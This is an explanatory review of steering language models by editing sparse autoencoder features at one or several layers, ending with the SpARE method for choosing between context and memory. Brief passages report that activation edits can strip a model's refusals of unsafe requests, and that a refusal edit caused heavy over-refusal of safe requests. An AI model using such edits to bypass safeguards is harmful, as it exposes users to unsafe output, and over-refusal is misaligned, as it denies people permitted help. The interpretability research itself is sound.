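# Steering language models with sparse autoencoder features from several layers, and its use against harmful or biased output

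## Layers, sparse autoencoders and steering

Steering changes a language model's output by altering its internal vectors while it runs, without retraining. Some steering methods take their vectors from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that split a model's internal state into thousands of directions, many of which people can interpret. Researchers mostly apply such a vector at one layer. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) changed directions at many layers in the same pass. They wrote in their impact statement that this kind of control could "allow developers to steer models away from harmful or biased outputs".

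In their own experiments, they steered text towards or away from subjects such as particle physics, weddings and religion, but did not measure harm or bias. They also warned that other people could use the technique to bypass a model's safeguards. The use of steering for safety therefore began as an untested prediction. How far that prediction holds depends on whether editing several layers controls a model better than editing one, and on whether being able to control a topic also means being able to control harm.

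### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, the Google model that Laptev and colleagues steered, it has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. Each layer has two working parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token by itself. Both read the residual stream and add their output to it. In simplified form, if $h_l$ is the vector after layer $l$, then

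$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l.$$

What an early layer adds to the running sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A vector that a researcher adds after layer 5 therefore becomes part of the input to every later layer, so edits at several layers can reinforce or interfere with one another. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token.

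### How a sparse autoencoder splits the vector

The individual entries of the residual stream are hard to read. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than its vector has entries, so it has to store them as overlapping directions. An SAE tries to recover those directions. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

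The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with about 16,000 entries in the dictionaries that Laptev and colleagues used. Each entry belongs to one feature, and its value is that feature's activation. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector: it multiplies each active feature's decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by the activation and sums the results. Training minimises

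$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total size of the activations, so training favours reconstructing each vector from few features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

Newer SAEs often control the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every activation below a learned threshold, and its training penalises the number that remain. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU and keeps every decoder vector at length one, so a feature's activation alone determines the size of its contribution.

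In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are mostly interpretable. If that is right, interpretability researchers have less need for SAEs, though they could still use a decoder direction to steer a model.

### Why each layer has its own numbering

An SAE learns the vectors of one location in one model. For the public collection described in *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a separate SAE on the residual stream of every layer. That training does not link feature 500 at layer 10 to feature 500 at layer 11. The order of features is arbitrary, since reordering the decoder's columns and the encoder to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Laptev and colleagues therefore identify a feature by layer, location and number. For example, 24/res/14548 is feature 14548 in the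 residual stream at layer 24.

Even two training runs at the same layer yield different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting point and counted a feature as shared if the other run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the five models with the strongest effect, 47–63% of all features were shared, but only 5–11% of the 50 features whose removal hurt the model most. A feature number therefore identifies a feature only within one specific SAE, and steering "the same" feature at several layers first requires a rule for matching features across dictionaries.

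### Labels

Training produces numbered features, which people name afterwards, usually with another language model's help. They collect the passages on which a feature activates most strongly, show them to a strong model and ask it to describe briefly what the passages share. Some researchers also score the description by testing how well a second model can use it to predict the feature's activations. Neuronpedia (2026), an open-source interpretability platform, lets visitors search more than 50 million features and other vectors, many with such descriptions. Laptev and colleagues used its labels to choose their starting features.

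A label of this kind describes the text that activates a feature, but steering depends on how the feature's decoder direction affects the text that follows, and the two may differ. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, measured how often steering matched the label in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They added the directions of 300 sampled features, one at a time, while the model responded to three prompts, and had GPT-5.1 judge whether the output had moved towards the concept in the label. It had in 57 of 900 cases (6.3%). The label's quality score barely predicted success (rank correlation 0.060). When they trained the SAE with an extra penalty on its weights, success rose to 13.0% and the correlation to 0.144. They tried only one steering strength on this one model, so the success rates may well be higher elsewhere.

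Steering with a feature can produce text that its label does not predict. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) found that a layer 12 feature of Gemma 2 2B labelled "mentions of London and its associated contexts" produced text about fashion, design and exhibitions when added at high strength. Laptev and colleagues later traced similar features back through the earlier layers and found fashion-related ones there. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a comparable example for a single neuron rather than an SAE feature. The neuron adds the token "John" when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

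### Adding, rescaling and removing a feature

Let $h$ be the residual stream at one token, $d$ a feature's decoder direction and $a$ the feature's activation at that token. Adding the feature with steering strength $s$ gives $h + s\,d$. Multiplying the feature's existing contribution, $a\,d$, by a factor $r$ gives $h + (r-1)\,a\,d$. Setting $r=0$ removes this contribution and gives $h - a\,d$.

Take a toy residual stream with three entries, $h=(3,1,2)$, a direction $d=(0.6,0.8,0)$ of length one, and an activation $a=2$.

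| Operation | Calculation | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| Add with strength 5 | $h+5d$ | (6, 5, 2) |
| Rescale by a factor of 2 | $h+2d$ | (4.2, 2.6, 2) |
| Remove | $h-2d$ | (1.8, −0.6, 2) |

Adding works even where the feature is inactive, so it can bring a new subject into a text, while rescaling and removal do nothing at a token where $a=0$. Some editors suppress a feature by adding its direction with a negative strength. This subtracts the same amount at every token they edit, whether or not the feature was active, and can push the vector well past the point where the feature is absent. Removal can leave part of the vector's component along $d$ in place. The original $h$ extends 2.6 units along $d$, but the SAE assigns only 2 of them to the feature, so 0.6 remains after the subtraction.

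The Qwen Team give a simple example of suppression. A Qwen3 model given an English prompt switched to Chinese partway through its answer. The team ranked the active features, found a strong one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. This is one chosen example, reported without a success rate.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one refusal-related direction at layer 19 of the chat model Qwen3-4B and counted answers containing stock refusal phrases. They used XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that merely sound alarming. Refusals of unsafe requests rose from 68.5% to 95.0%, but refusals of safe requests also rose, from 3.2% to 51.6%. This over-refusal would make the model useless for many ordinary purposes. Steering with a randomly chosen feature instead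 cut refusals of unsafe requests to 2.3%, so a careless edit can also remove a safeguard the model already had.

Steering does not require an SAE. A plain steering vector is the difference between two averages,

$$v=\mu-\nu,$$

where $\mu$ might be the mean residual stream over a set of harmful requests and $\nu$ the mean over harmless ones, at the same layer and token position. An editor adds $v$ just as one adds a decoder direction. He and colleagues in fact used vectors of this kind to decide at which layer to look for their refusal feature. The plain vector needs two contrasting sets of texts and no dictionary, and it captures everything that separates the sets on average, including differences the editor did not intend. An SAE feature offers a narrower direction, if the dictionary happens to contain the right one.

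Steering strengths are not directly comparable across layers. McDougall and colleagues note that the typical size of the vectors varies by orders of magnitude between layers and locations in Gemma 3, so a strength of 5 may overwhelm the residual stream at one layer and hardly affect it at another.

### Why editors keep the original vector

Subtracting $2d$ from the original $h$ removes the feature's contribution and keeps the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The reconstruction $\hat h$ always misses some part $e$, so $h=\hat h+e$. Suppose that in the toy example $\hat h=(2.7,1.2,1.8)$ and $e=(0.3,-0.2,0.2)$. Editing the feature list $z$ instead to remove the feature, then running the decoder and putting the rebuilt vector into the model, would give the model $(1.5,-0.4,1.8)$. This vector lacks both the feature and $e$, which had nothing to do with the edit.

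The lost part can be large even when the SAE's overall score is high. In the middle layers of many models, a few enormous values put most of the variance along a single direction, so an SAE that reconstructs this direction well scores high overall even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across their models, the missing share ranged from 12% to 33%. They trained fairly small dictionaries on a modest amount of text, and released collections can do better. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the overall error, compared with roughly 890 times in their Qwen SAEs.

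He and colleagues measured how much reconstructions harm a model's performance by swapping them into Qwen3-1.7B, one layer at a time. The model kept most of its performance when the swap was at the first two layers, did markedly worse at layers 2–4, and did gradually better at deeper layers. Replacing the vector at many layers would risk such a loss at each one.

Keeping the error $e$ also has a drawback. If the SAE failed to capture part of a harmful concept, that part stays in $e$ even when features are removed.

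### Public collections that cover every layer

Multi-layer steering needs a dictionary at each layer it edits. Training a full set takes a lot of computation, so most researchers rely on public releases. Gemma Scope (2024) covers every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama Scope (2024) covers every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. McDougall and colleagues extended the coverage to five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also released crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for four layers together, so a feature has the same number at all four. *Qwen-Scope* covers all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. A full set is hard to survey by hand. For one of these models, which has 64 layers, Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* lists 81,920 features at each layer, or more than five million in total.

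Smaller groups and individuals have also released SAEs. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* covers the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B, and *REINS-SAE* covers all 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B-Base. *gemma-loupe* (shaw, 2026) covers all 35 text layers of the newer Gemma 4 E2B, with SAEs trained only on English text.

Many of these dictionaries come from base models, which have learned only to continue text, but harmful or biased output matters most in the instruction-tuned models that people talk to. All the *Qwen-Scope* models except the 27-billion-parameter one are base models. McDougall and colleagues supply further-trained SAEs for every instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model, and *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* covers each layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 E2B. He and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, but only for layers 0–8 of the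 8B model. They promised to publish the weights in the months after their paper. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses its own SAEs, 32 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 28 for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

SAEs trained on a base model can fail badly on its instruction-tuned version. *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* reports that three base-model SAEs had negative explained variance on the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 E4B at all three layers, so their reconstructions were worse than guessing the average vector. Further training on the instruction-tuned model's activations raised explained variance to between 81% and 87%.

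## Why a change at several layers differs from a change at one

An edit at one layer already affects all later layers, so editing a second one needs justification. Researchers have offered three reasons. Later layers may undo the first edit. The concept may develop over several layers, so that an edit at any one layer misses part of it. Several small edits may also distort the model's internal vectors less than one large edit.

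### Later layers can undo an edit

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model completes factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared how far the score of the model's preferred next token fell with how far it would have fallen if the outputs of later layers had stayed the same. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more to the score than usual. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the score but lowered it less after the replacement.

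This compensation is called self-repair. If it also happens in steering, a model might rebuild a concept at layer 15 after an editor removed it at layer 10, and a second edit at layer 16 would remove it again. But McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers, a much cruder operation than subtracting one feature, and they left open whether models repair features too.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed only single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, from several families of models running on ordinary text. Repair still occurred, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model predicted the correct token better without the head. Normalization may have accounted for 30% of the repair. Before a model turns the residual stream vector into scores, it divides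 the vector by a measure of its length. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the division scales up whatever remains. Removing more components at later layers would not prevent this kind of repair.

A more recent result is closer to steering because it concerns models running normally. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the contributions of neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers scaled up one layer's contribution, the next layer's opposing contribution grew almost in proportion.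 The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and amplified others by about half.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering often needs extreme strengths, but they did not test a steering vector. Even if they are right, steering at several layers is only one possible remedy. Another is to use a larger strength at one layer, since the correction starts to weaken once the previous layer's output exceeds about twice its normal size. A third, which they propose, is to choose a direction that the next layer does not correct.

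Self-repair may also help steering. Laptev and colleagues hypothesise that removing a topic at an early layer lets later layers recover general linguistic information, which keeps the text fluent without bringing the topic back. Self-repair could therefore favour one early edit if later layers restore only fluency, or repeated edits if they also restore the topic.

### Concepts that form over several layers

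Early layers tend to hold low-level features and deeper layers more abstract ones, a pattern that *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) traces to work from 2021. To find where features arise in Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues checked whether each active feature's closest match was active in the previous layer's residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output. The origins were often unclear up to about layer 5. Features that seemed to come from the MLP alone became more common around layer 18 and then declined, and most features in the last layers came from the layer before.

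A concept may thus have a clear feature at layer 20 and only ingredients at layer 3. An edit at layer 20 cannot change what the layers in between have already computed from those ingredients. An edit at layer 3 can affect those computations, but the ingredients may also serve many other purposes.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer model. When a layer 2 feature for Estonia was active, two layer 1 features were almost always active too, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This resembles a logical AND. The researchers also found patterns resembling a logical OR, in which either of two layer 1 features about current events was enough to predict a layer 2 feature for the word "currently". If these relations are causal, removing either layer 1 feature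 could block the Estonia feature, but both would have to be removed to block the "currently" feature. The evidence is mainly that the features activate together. When the researchers removed earlier features to test for causation, correlation only weakly predicted the effect.

Features also become more specialised in later layers. A layer 5 feature responded to "special" in several contexts, while a related feature at layer 7 responded to "Special" in the titles of law-enforcement officials. Suppressing the layer 5 feature to remove the layer 7 one would probably affect unrelated uses of the word. Editing more layers can change a concept at more stages of its development, but it also increases the risk of removing something else.

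### Finding the same feature at another layer

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treated the matching of features across layers as a problem of reordering. If two layers contain similar features under different numbers, some permutation of one dictionary should line it up with the other. Using decoder directions, their method looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that minimises

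$$\sum_i \lVert d_i^{A}-d_{\pi(i)}^{B}\rVert^2,$$

where $d_i^A$ is the direction of feature $i$ at layer A and $d_{\pi(i)}^B$ that of its partner at layer B. A standard assignment algorithm solves this from the SAE weights alone, without running any text through the model. In most experiments they also included the encoder weights, although the decoder alone worked about as well.

The vectors in Gemma 2 grow with depth. The JumpReLU thresholds reflect this growth, but the decoder directions do not, because they have similar lengths at every layer. Balagansky and colleagues therefore "fold" each threshold into the weights. They divide the feature's encoder weights by the threshold and multiply its decoder direction by it. For example, a feature with threshold 2, activation 6 and decoder direction $d$ contributes $6d$. After folding, its activation is 3 and its decoder vector is $2d$, so it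 still contributes $6d$. Folding leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the matching take scale into account.

Folding improved the matches. To check their meaning, the researchers had GPT-4o mini compare the Neuronpedia descriptions of matched features. It labeled almost none as the same in the first layers, and the number began to rise after layer 10. Similarity then faded with distance between layers but remained substantial for about five layers. The poor early results may be partly due to the choice of SAEs. Those at layers 2, 3 and 4 had about 141, 59 and 125 active features per token, respectively. When the researchers chose SAEs with more similar counts, the match explained more of the next layer's variance.

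They also skipped a layer altogether, translating its features into those of the next layer and rebuilding the vector from the translated features. From layer 10 onwards, this reduced performance only slightly. But a simpler procedure, which passed on the earlier layer's reconstruction without matching any features, did as well or better in their tests. The small loss is therefore mainly evidence that the residual stream changes slowly across those layers, and only limited evidence that the individual matches are correct.

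The method cannot measure what share of features has no counterpart, because one-to-one pairing gives every feature a partner, even a poor one. Some pairs between layers 19 and 20 were so far apart that the researchers concluded there was no similar feature. Laptev and colleagues later allowed several features to share one match, and linked such matches into flow graphs.

Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed on if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some feature in the next layer. By this standard, more than half the features appeared or disappeared at each layer of GPT-2 small, rising to 80% in the later layers. A feature for panic, by contrast, had close matches through the first six layers. The high turnover in later layers seems to conflict with the closer matches in the later layers of Gemma 2, but the models and the measures differ, and a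 lower threshold would have counted more features as passed on. The features that disappeared did not seem to be in the part of the vector that the next SAE failed to reconstruct, and they may have split or merged.

Features with similar directions do not necessarily have similar activations. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved that two features can have identical directions but never be active together, or can have directions at right angles but activations that always rise and fall together. Their proof concerns SAEs at one location and does not establish how often either case occurs in practice.

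In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) measured how many causal links between features a search for similar decoder directions would miss. In Pythia-160M, a small model, they looked for cases in which a residual stream feature at layer 7 and an MLP feature at layer 8 together predicted a residual stream feature at layer 8. They then removed the MLP feature and counted the link as strong if the predicted feature changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong links, the predicted feature had a cosine below 0.7 with both other features. In a selected set of links from the larger Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 53.6%. A high cosine was still informative. When the MLP feature and the predicted feature in Pythia had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% of the links were strong. Someone who selects features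 to edit by their similar directions will therefore find many real links but may miss most of the others.

### Small changes can add up or cancel

The third argument for editing several layers is that it avoids one drastic change. Laptev and colleagues point out that strongly suppressing a feature may require a change large enough to push the model's internal vectors away from their usual distribution. If an editor knows which earlier features feed into that feature, reducing each of them a little may be enough. In their steering experiments, they scored the generated text rather than the internal vectors, so the claim about the vectors remains an inference.

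The argument works best for removing features. If an early edit weakens the inputs to a later feature, that feature activates less, leaving less of it to remove. The argument applies less well to adding features. Suppose an editor adds the same direction at four layers and the model carries each addition forward unchanged. After the fourth edit, the residual stream has moved as far as it would have with a single addition four times the size. Only the layers between the edits receive a smaller change.

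Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) warn in *CircuitSteer* that changes at several layers can build up until the text loses its fluency, and that directions for the same concept can conflict across layers. For the conflict they cite Balagansky and colleagues, whose paper mainly reports features that match. The results of Droste and colleagues are more relevant, but most of the strongly linked residual stream features in their Pythia data had cosines near zero. Such directions don't reinforce each other, but they would cancel only if their cosines were negative.

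An editor can reduce the build-up by choosing each change in light of the earlier ones. Mean-AcT, a method described in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), estimates each layer's steering vectors after applying the changes at earlier layers. Removing a feature can also take earlier changes into account if the editor recomputes the feature's activation during the edited run, but adding a fixed amount does not.

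### Comparing equal total doses

The combined effect of several additions depends on how well their directions agree. Suppose an editor adds $n$ directions of length one, $d_1,\dots,d_n$, at successive layers, each with strength $a$, and every pair has cosine $c$. If we ignore what the layers in between do, the total dose is the length of the sum. Its square is

$$\Bigl\lVert\sum_i a\,d_i\Bigr\rVert^2=a^2\Bigl(\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i\neq j}d_i\cdot d_j\Bigr)=a^2\bigl(n+n(n-1)c\bigr),$$

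so the total dose is $a\sqrt{n+n(n-1)c}$. For four layers this gives:

| Cosine between directions | Total dose |
|---|---|
| 1 | $4a$ |
| 0.5 | about $3.2a$ |
| 0 | $2a$ |
| −0.2 | about $1.3a$ |

Four additions of length $a$ cancel completely if every pair of their directions has a cosine of −1/3, the lowest value that all the pairs can share. Saadatinia and colleagues keep only linked features whose directions have a cosine above 0.10. This threshold is lenient, because four additions at exactly that cosine would combine to a length of about $2.3a$.

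Comparing four edits of strength $a$ with one edit of strength $a$ is therefore unfair. At a cosine of 0.5, the four edits combined are more than three times as large as the single edit, and any advantage could come from that difference in size alone. A fair test would raise the single edit to about $3.2a$, or reduce each of the four edits to about $0.32a$ and leave the single edit at $a$.

Adding the same total amount of a direction can have different effects depending on which layers receive it. Suppose steering adds an amount $a$ of the same direction at each of four consecutive layers, and each layer halves whatever it receives along that direction. Just after the fourth addition, $a(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18)$, or about $1.9a$, remains. A single addition of $4a$ at the first of these layers would have shrunk to $0.5a$ by then, while the same addition at the last layer would still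 be $4a$. Multi-layer steering would therefore look much stronger than a single addition at the first layer and much weaker than one at the last. A comparison with single-layer steering needs a well-chosen layer as well as a matching total.

The formula also treats a strength of $a$ as equivalent at every layer, although the size of the residual stream varies by layer. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, accounts for this by scaling each direction by the typical vector length at its layer. When researchers remove a feature, the size of the change also varies from token to token with the feature's activation, so they would have to measure the changes actually made.

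The total dose measures how far the vector moves, regardless of direction. Four additions of size $a$ at right angles to each other have a total dose of $2a$ but move the vector only $a$ in each direction. If only one of them carries the intended concept, the other three add distortion without adding control. Researchers therefore need to compare both the intended effect and text quality at each dose.

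## Choosing between context and memory: SpARE

A language model that answers a question from a supplied passage can also draw on what it memorised in training, and the two may disagree. If the passage states that the capital of France is London, the model could answer "London" or "Paris". *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, October 2024) introduced SpARE, a method for controlling which source the model follows. SpARE, which appeared before Laptev and colleagues' paper, changes SAE features at four to six layers in the same pass.

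Either source can be the right one to follow, because a passage may contain newer information than the training data or may contain misinformation. The experiments used two question sets, NQSwap and Macnoise, whose makers had replaced the correct answer in each passage with a different one. Every prompt began with three worked examples in which the passage matched the model's memory, so the examples did not indicate which source to prefer.

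### Selecting the features

Zhao and colleagues first ran each model without steering on passages that conflicted with what it had memorized, and sorted the cases by whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer, and encoded it with the SAE for that layer. They then averaged each feature's activation within each group. The method needed about 128 recorded cases to work well.

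They then scored each feature by its mutual information with the behaviour. If $Z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $Y$ is the source that the answer follows, the score is

$$I(Z_i;Y)=\sum_{z}\sum_{y}P(z,y)\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}.$$

The score is zero if the activation carries no information about the source, and it grows as the activation becomes a better predictor of the source. Because the score does not show which source a feature favours, the researchers classed a feature as a context feature if its average activation was higher when the model followed the passage than when it relied on memory, and otherwise as a memory feature.

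In each layer, SpARE keeps the highest-scoring features until they account for a set share of the layer's total mutual information: 7% in Llama 3 8B, 6% in Llama 2 7B and 1% in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma, this left about 400 features across six layers, with 55 to 107 in each. Because SpARE ranks each layer separately, it does not have to match features across dictionaries.

### An edit that depends on the input

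Suppose a user wants the model to answer from memory. Let $z_i$ be a feature's current activation, $c_i$ the average activation of a context feature in the passage-following cases, and $m_i$ the average activation of a memory feature in the memory-following cases. All other values of $c_i$ and $m_i$ are zero. SpARE calculates an amount to remove and an amount to add:

$$z_i^-=\min(z_i,\,c_i),\qquad z_i^+=\max(m_i-z_i,\,0).$$

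With decoder directions $d_i$ and steering strength $s$, the new residual stream is

$$h'=h+s\Bigl(\sum_i z_i^+d_i-\sum_i z_i^-d_i\Bigr).$$

The first formula never removes more of a context feature than is present. The second only tops up a memory feature to its usual level. To steer towards the passage instead, the two groups swap roles. These invented activations show the effect:

| Feature | Current activation | Usual level | Change at $s=1$ | Change at $s=2$ |
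|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context feature A | 2 | 3 | −2 | −4 |
| Context feature B | 5 | 3 | −3 | −6 |
| Memory feature A | 1 | 4 | +3 | +6 |
| Memory feature B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

At a strength of 1, the edit removes context feature A exactly and raises memory feature A to its usual level. At a strength of 2 it overshoots both, so the caps are strict only up to a strength of 1. Zhao and colleagues used 2 for Llama 3, 2.2 for Llama 2, and 1.8 (towards memory) or 3 (towards context) for Gemma. The edit still depends on the input, since a feature already at its target level stays unchanged.

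This dependence could also limit how much the changes build up across layers. If an edit at layer 13 has already raised the memory features at layer 14, the second formula adds less at layer 14. Zhao and colleagues did not measure this effect.

The formula keeps the original residual stream. When the researchers put the edited SAE reconstruction into the model instead, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

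The researchers edited layers 12 to 15 in Llama 2 7B, 13 to 16 in Llama 3 8B, and 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 in Gemma 2 9B, always at only the last position of the prompt. They chose the layers partly by using simple classifiers trained to tell from the residual stream whether a passage contradicted the model's memory. These classifiers worked best in the middle layers. The researchers tried no other range for Llama 2. No public SAEs existed for that model, and training their own took about 300 GPU-hours per layer.

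### Results

The measure is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the one that the chosen source supports. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | NQSwap, towards memory | NQSwap, towards context | Macnoise, towards memory | Macnoise, towards context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.6 | 42.7 | 19.0 | 69.4 |
| TaskVec | 24.2 | 41.9 | 21.2 | 88.5 |
| ActAdd | 37.9 | 51.9 | 26.2 | 73.0 |
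| CAD | 33.7 | 65.7 | 28.6 | 78.7 |
| Worked examples | 43.7 | 73.4 | 29.5 | 51.8 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 77.7 | 30.7 | 92.2 |

ActAdd adds a plain steering vector computed from the two groups. TaskVec replaces the residual stream at one layer with the average for the desired behaviour. CAD runs the model with and without the passage and exaggerates or reverses the difference between the two predictions. The "worked examples" row uses a prompt containing examples of the model following the desired source, without any steering.

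SpARE came first in all four columns, and results for the other two models were similar. On NQSwap, steering Gemma towards memory raised the share of answers that matched memory from 26.3% to 44.1%, and steering it towards context raised the share that matched the context from 46.0% to 73.8%. But SpARE's lead over worked examples was sometimes tiny. For Gemma steered towards memory, it was one percentage point, less than the variation between sets of examples. Steering towards memory was harder throughout, and even with SpARE fewer than half the answers matched memory.

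### Removing and adding together

Zhao and colleagues tested three reduced versions of SpARE on NQSwap. One ignored the current activations, always subtracting and adding the full averages, and performed about as well as no steering. A version that only removed features scored zero for both sources, and one that only added them did worse than no steering.

The researchers take the zero score as a sign that SpARE effectively removes the features behind the original behaviour. But nonsense answers, which match neither source, would also score zero on exact match. The steering strengths they list were also tuned for the full method, so a reduced version might have done better with its own setting.

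Later work suggests that steering this choice does not always require both adding and removing features. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran SpARE on questions that the models had originally answered from memory, and compared it with their own method, which adds fixed amounts of 8 to 15 features and removes none. Averaged over three models and both question sets, their method moved 66.8% of answers to the passage, against 56.7% for SpARE. They also tried removal but found it less effective and harder to control. Capping may matter for SpARE because SpARE changes dozens of features per layer, many of them irrelevant to the choice. Zhang and colleagues steered only towards the passage, so steering towards memory may still require removal.

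### One layer or several

Zhao and colleagues also applied SpARE to one layer at a time in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Control was strongest in the middle layers. Their plot has no exact values, but its axis is marked only up to 70%, so the best single layer in Llama 3 probably did no better than the 77.7% reached with four layers together.

That is not enough to show that several layers beat the best single one. The researchers do not compare the two results, and they do not describe tuning the strength separately for the single-layer runs. Four edits at the same strength may add up to a much larger change than one. The main results do not show that extra layers help either. For ActAdd and the other methods that edit the residual stream, the researchers tried different layers and reported the best. SpARE's advantage over them could come from its SAE features, its capped edit or its extra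 layers.

Two other groups controlled the same choice from a single layer. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to obey instructions such as "Ignore the context". They then looked for a direction $u$ of length one at layer 16 that carried the instruction. To find it, they took two prompts that differed only in the instruction, swapped the parts of their residual streams along $u$, and adjusted $u$ until the answer followed the swapped-in instruction. Afterwards they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component along $u$ by hand:

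$$h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u+k\,u,$$

with $k=6$ for the passage and $k=-6$ for memory. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both directions. The steered model managed this for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it received written instructions. The same direction also worked on the ordinary instruct model without fine-tuning, where it reached 73% and clearly beat written instructions.

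Minder and colleagues also found that replacing the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model's choice. The decision therefore seems to form over several layers, nearly the same ones that SpARE edits in Llama 3 8B, but an edit at the last of them can control it. This weakens the argument that a concept formed over several layers needs an edit at each. The two methods' percentages are not comparable, however, because Minder and colleagues trained their direction on labelled pairs and used different questions.

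Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did use an SAE. They added a single feature at a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B and tuned the strength for each feature. The best features turned nearly 100% of memory-based answers into passage-based ones. An answer counted as passage-based if it shared enough words with the passage, a looser test than exact match. Steering towards memory, where the answer had to be correct, again worked less well.

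Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of several layers. In Gemma 2 9B, they first found that some single features at layers 30 and 31 corrected more answers than all of SpARE's features at the same layer. They then selected eight features from layers 24 to 28, which worked better together than any one did alone. However, the doses were not matched. They multiplied each feature's highest known activation by 2 when adding it alone and by 0.9 when adding all eight. If the decoder directions have length one, the single edits ranged in size from about 43 to 177. The combined edit had a total dose of about 122 if the eight directions were at right angles and 313 if they all pointed the same way. The gain may therefore come from the additional layers, a larger dose or both.

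Their results also suggest that SpARE's choice of layers in Gemma was poor. They found the most influential feature at layer 28 and estimated that its pattern forms and acts mainly at layers 26 to 29, most of which SpARE skips. On Macnoise, their method switched 75.8% of Gemma's answers to the one given in the passage, compared with 43.0% for SpARE.

### From conflicting facts to harmful output

SpARE showed that SAE features can change a model's decisions as well as its topic, which makes it somewhat closer to a safety use than steering text towards weddings. But the choice between context and memory is unusually convenient to study because it has two known outcomes, the researchers can collect examples of both from the model itself, and a short answer shows which one occurred. Harmful output has no fixed pair of answers, and SpARE's training cases and tests included none.

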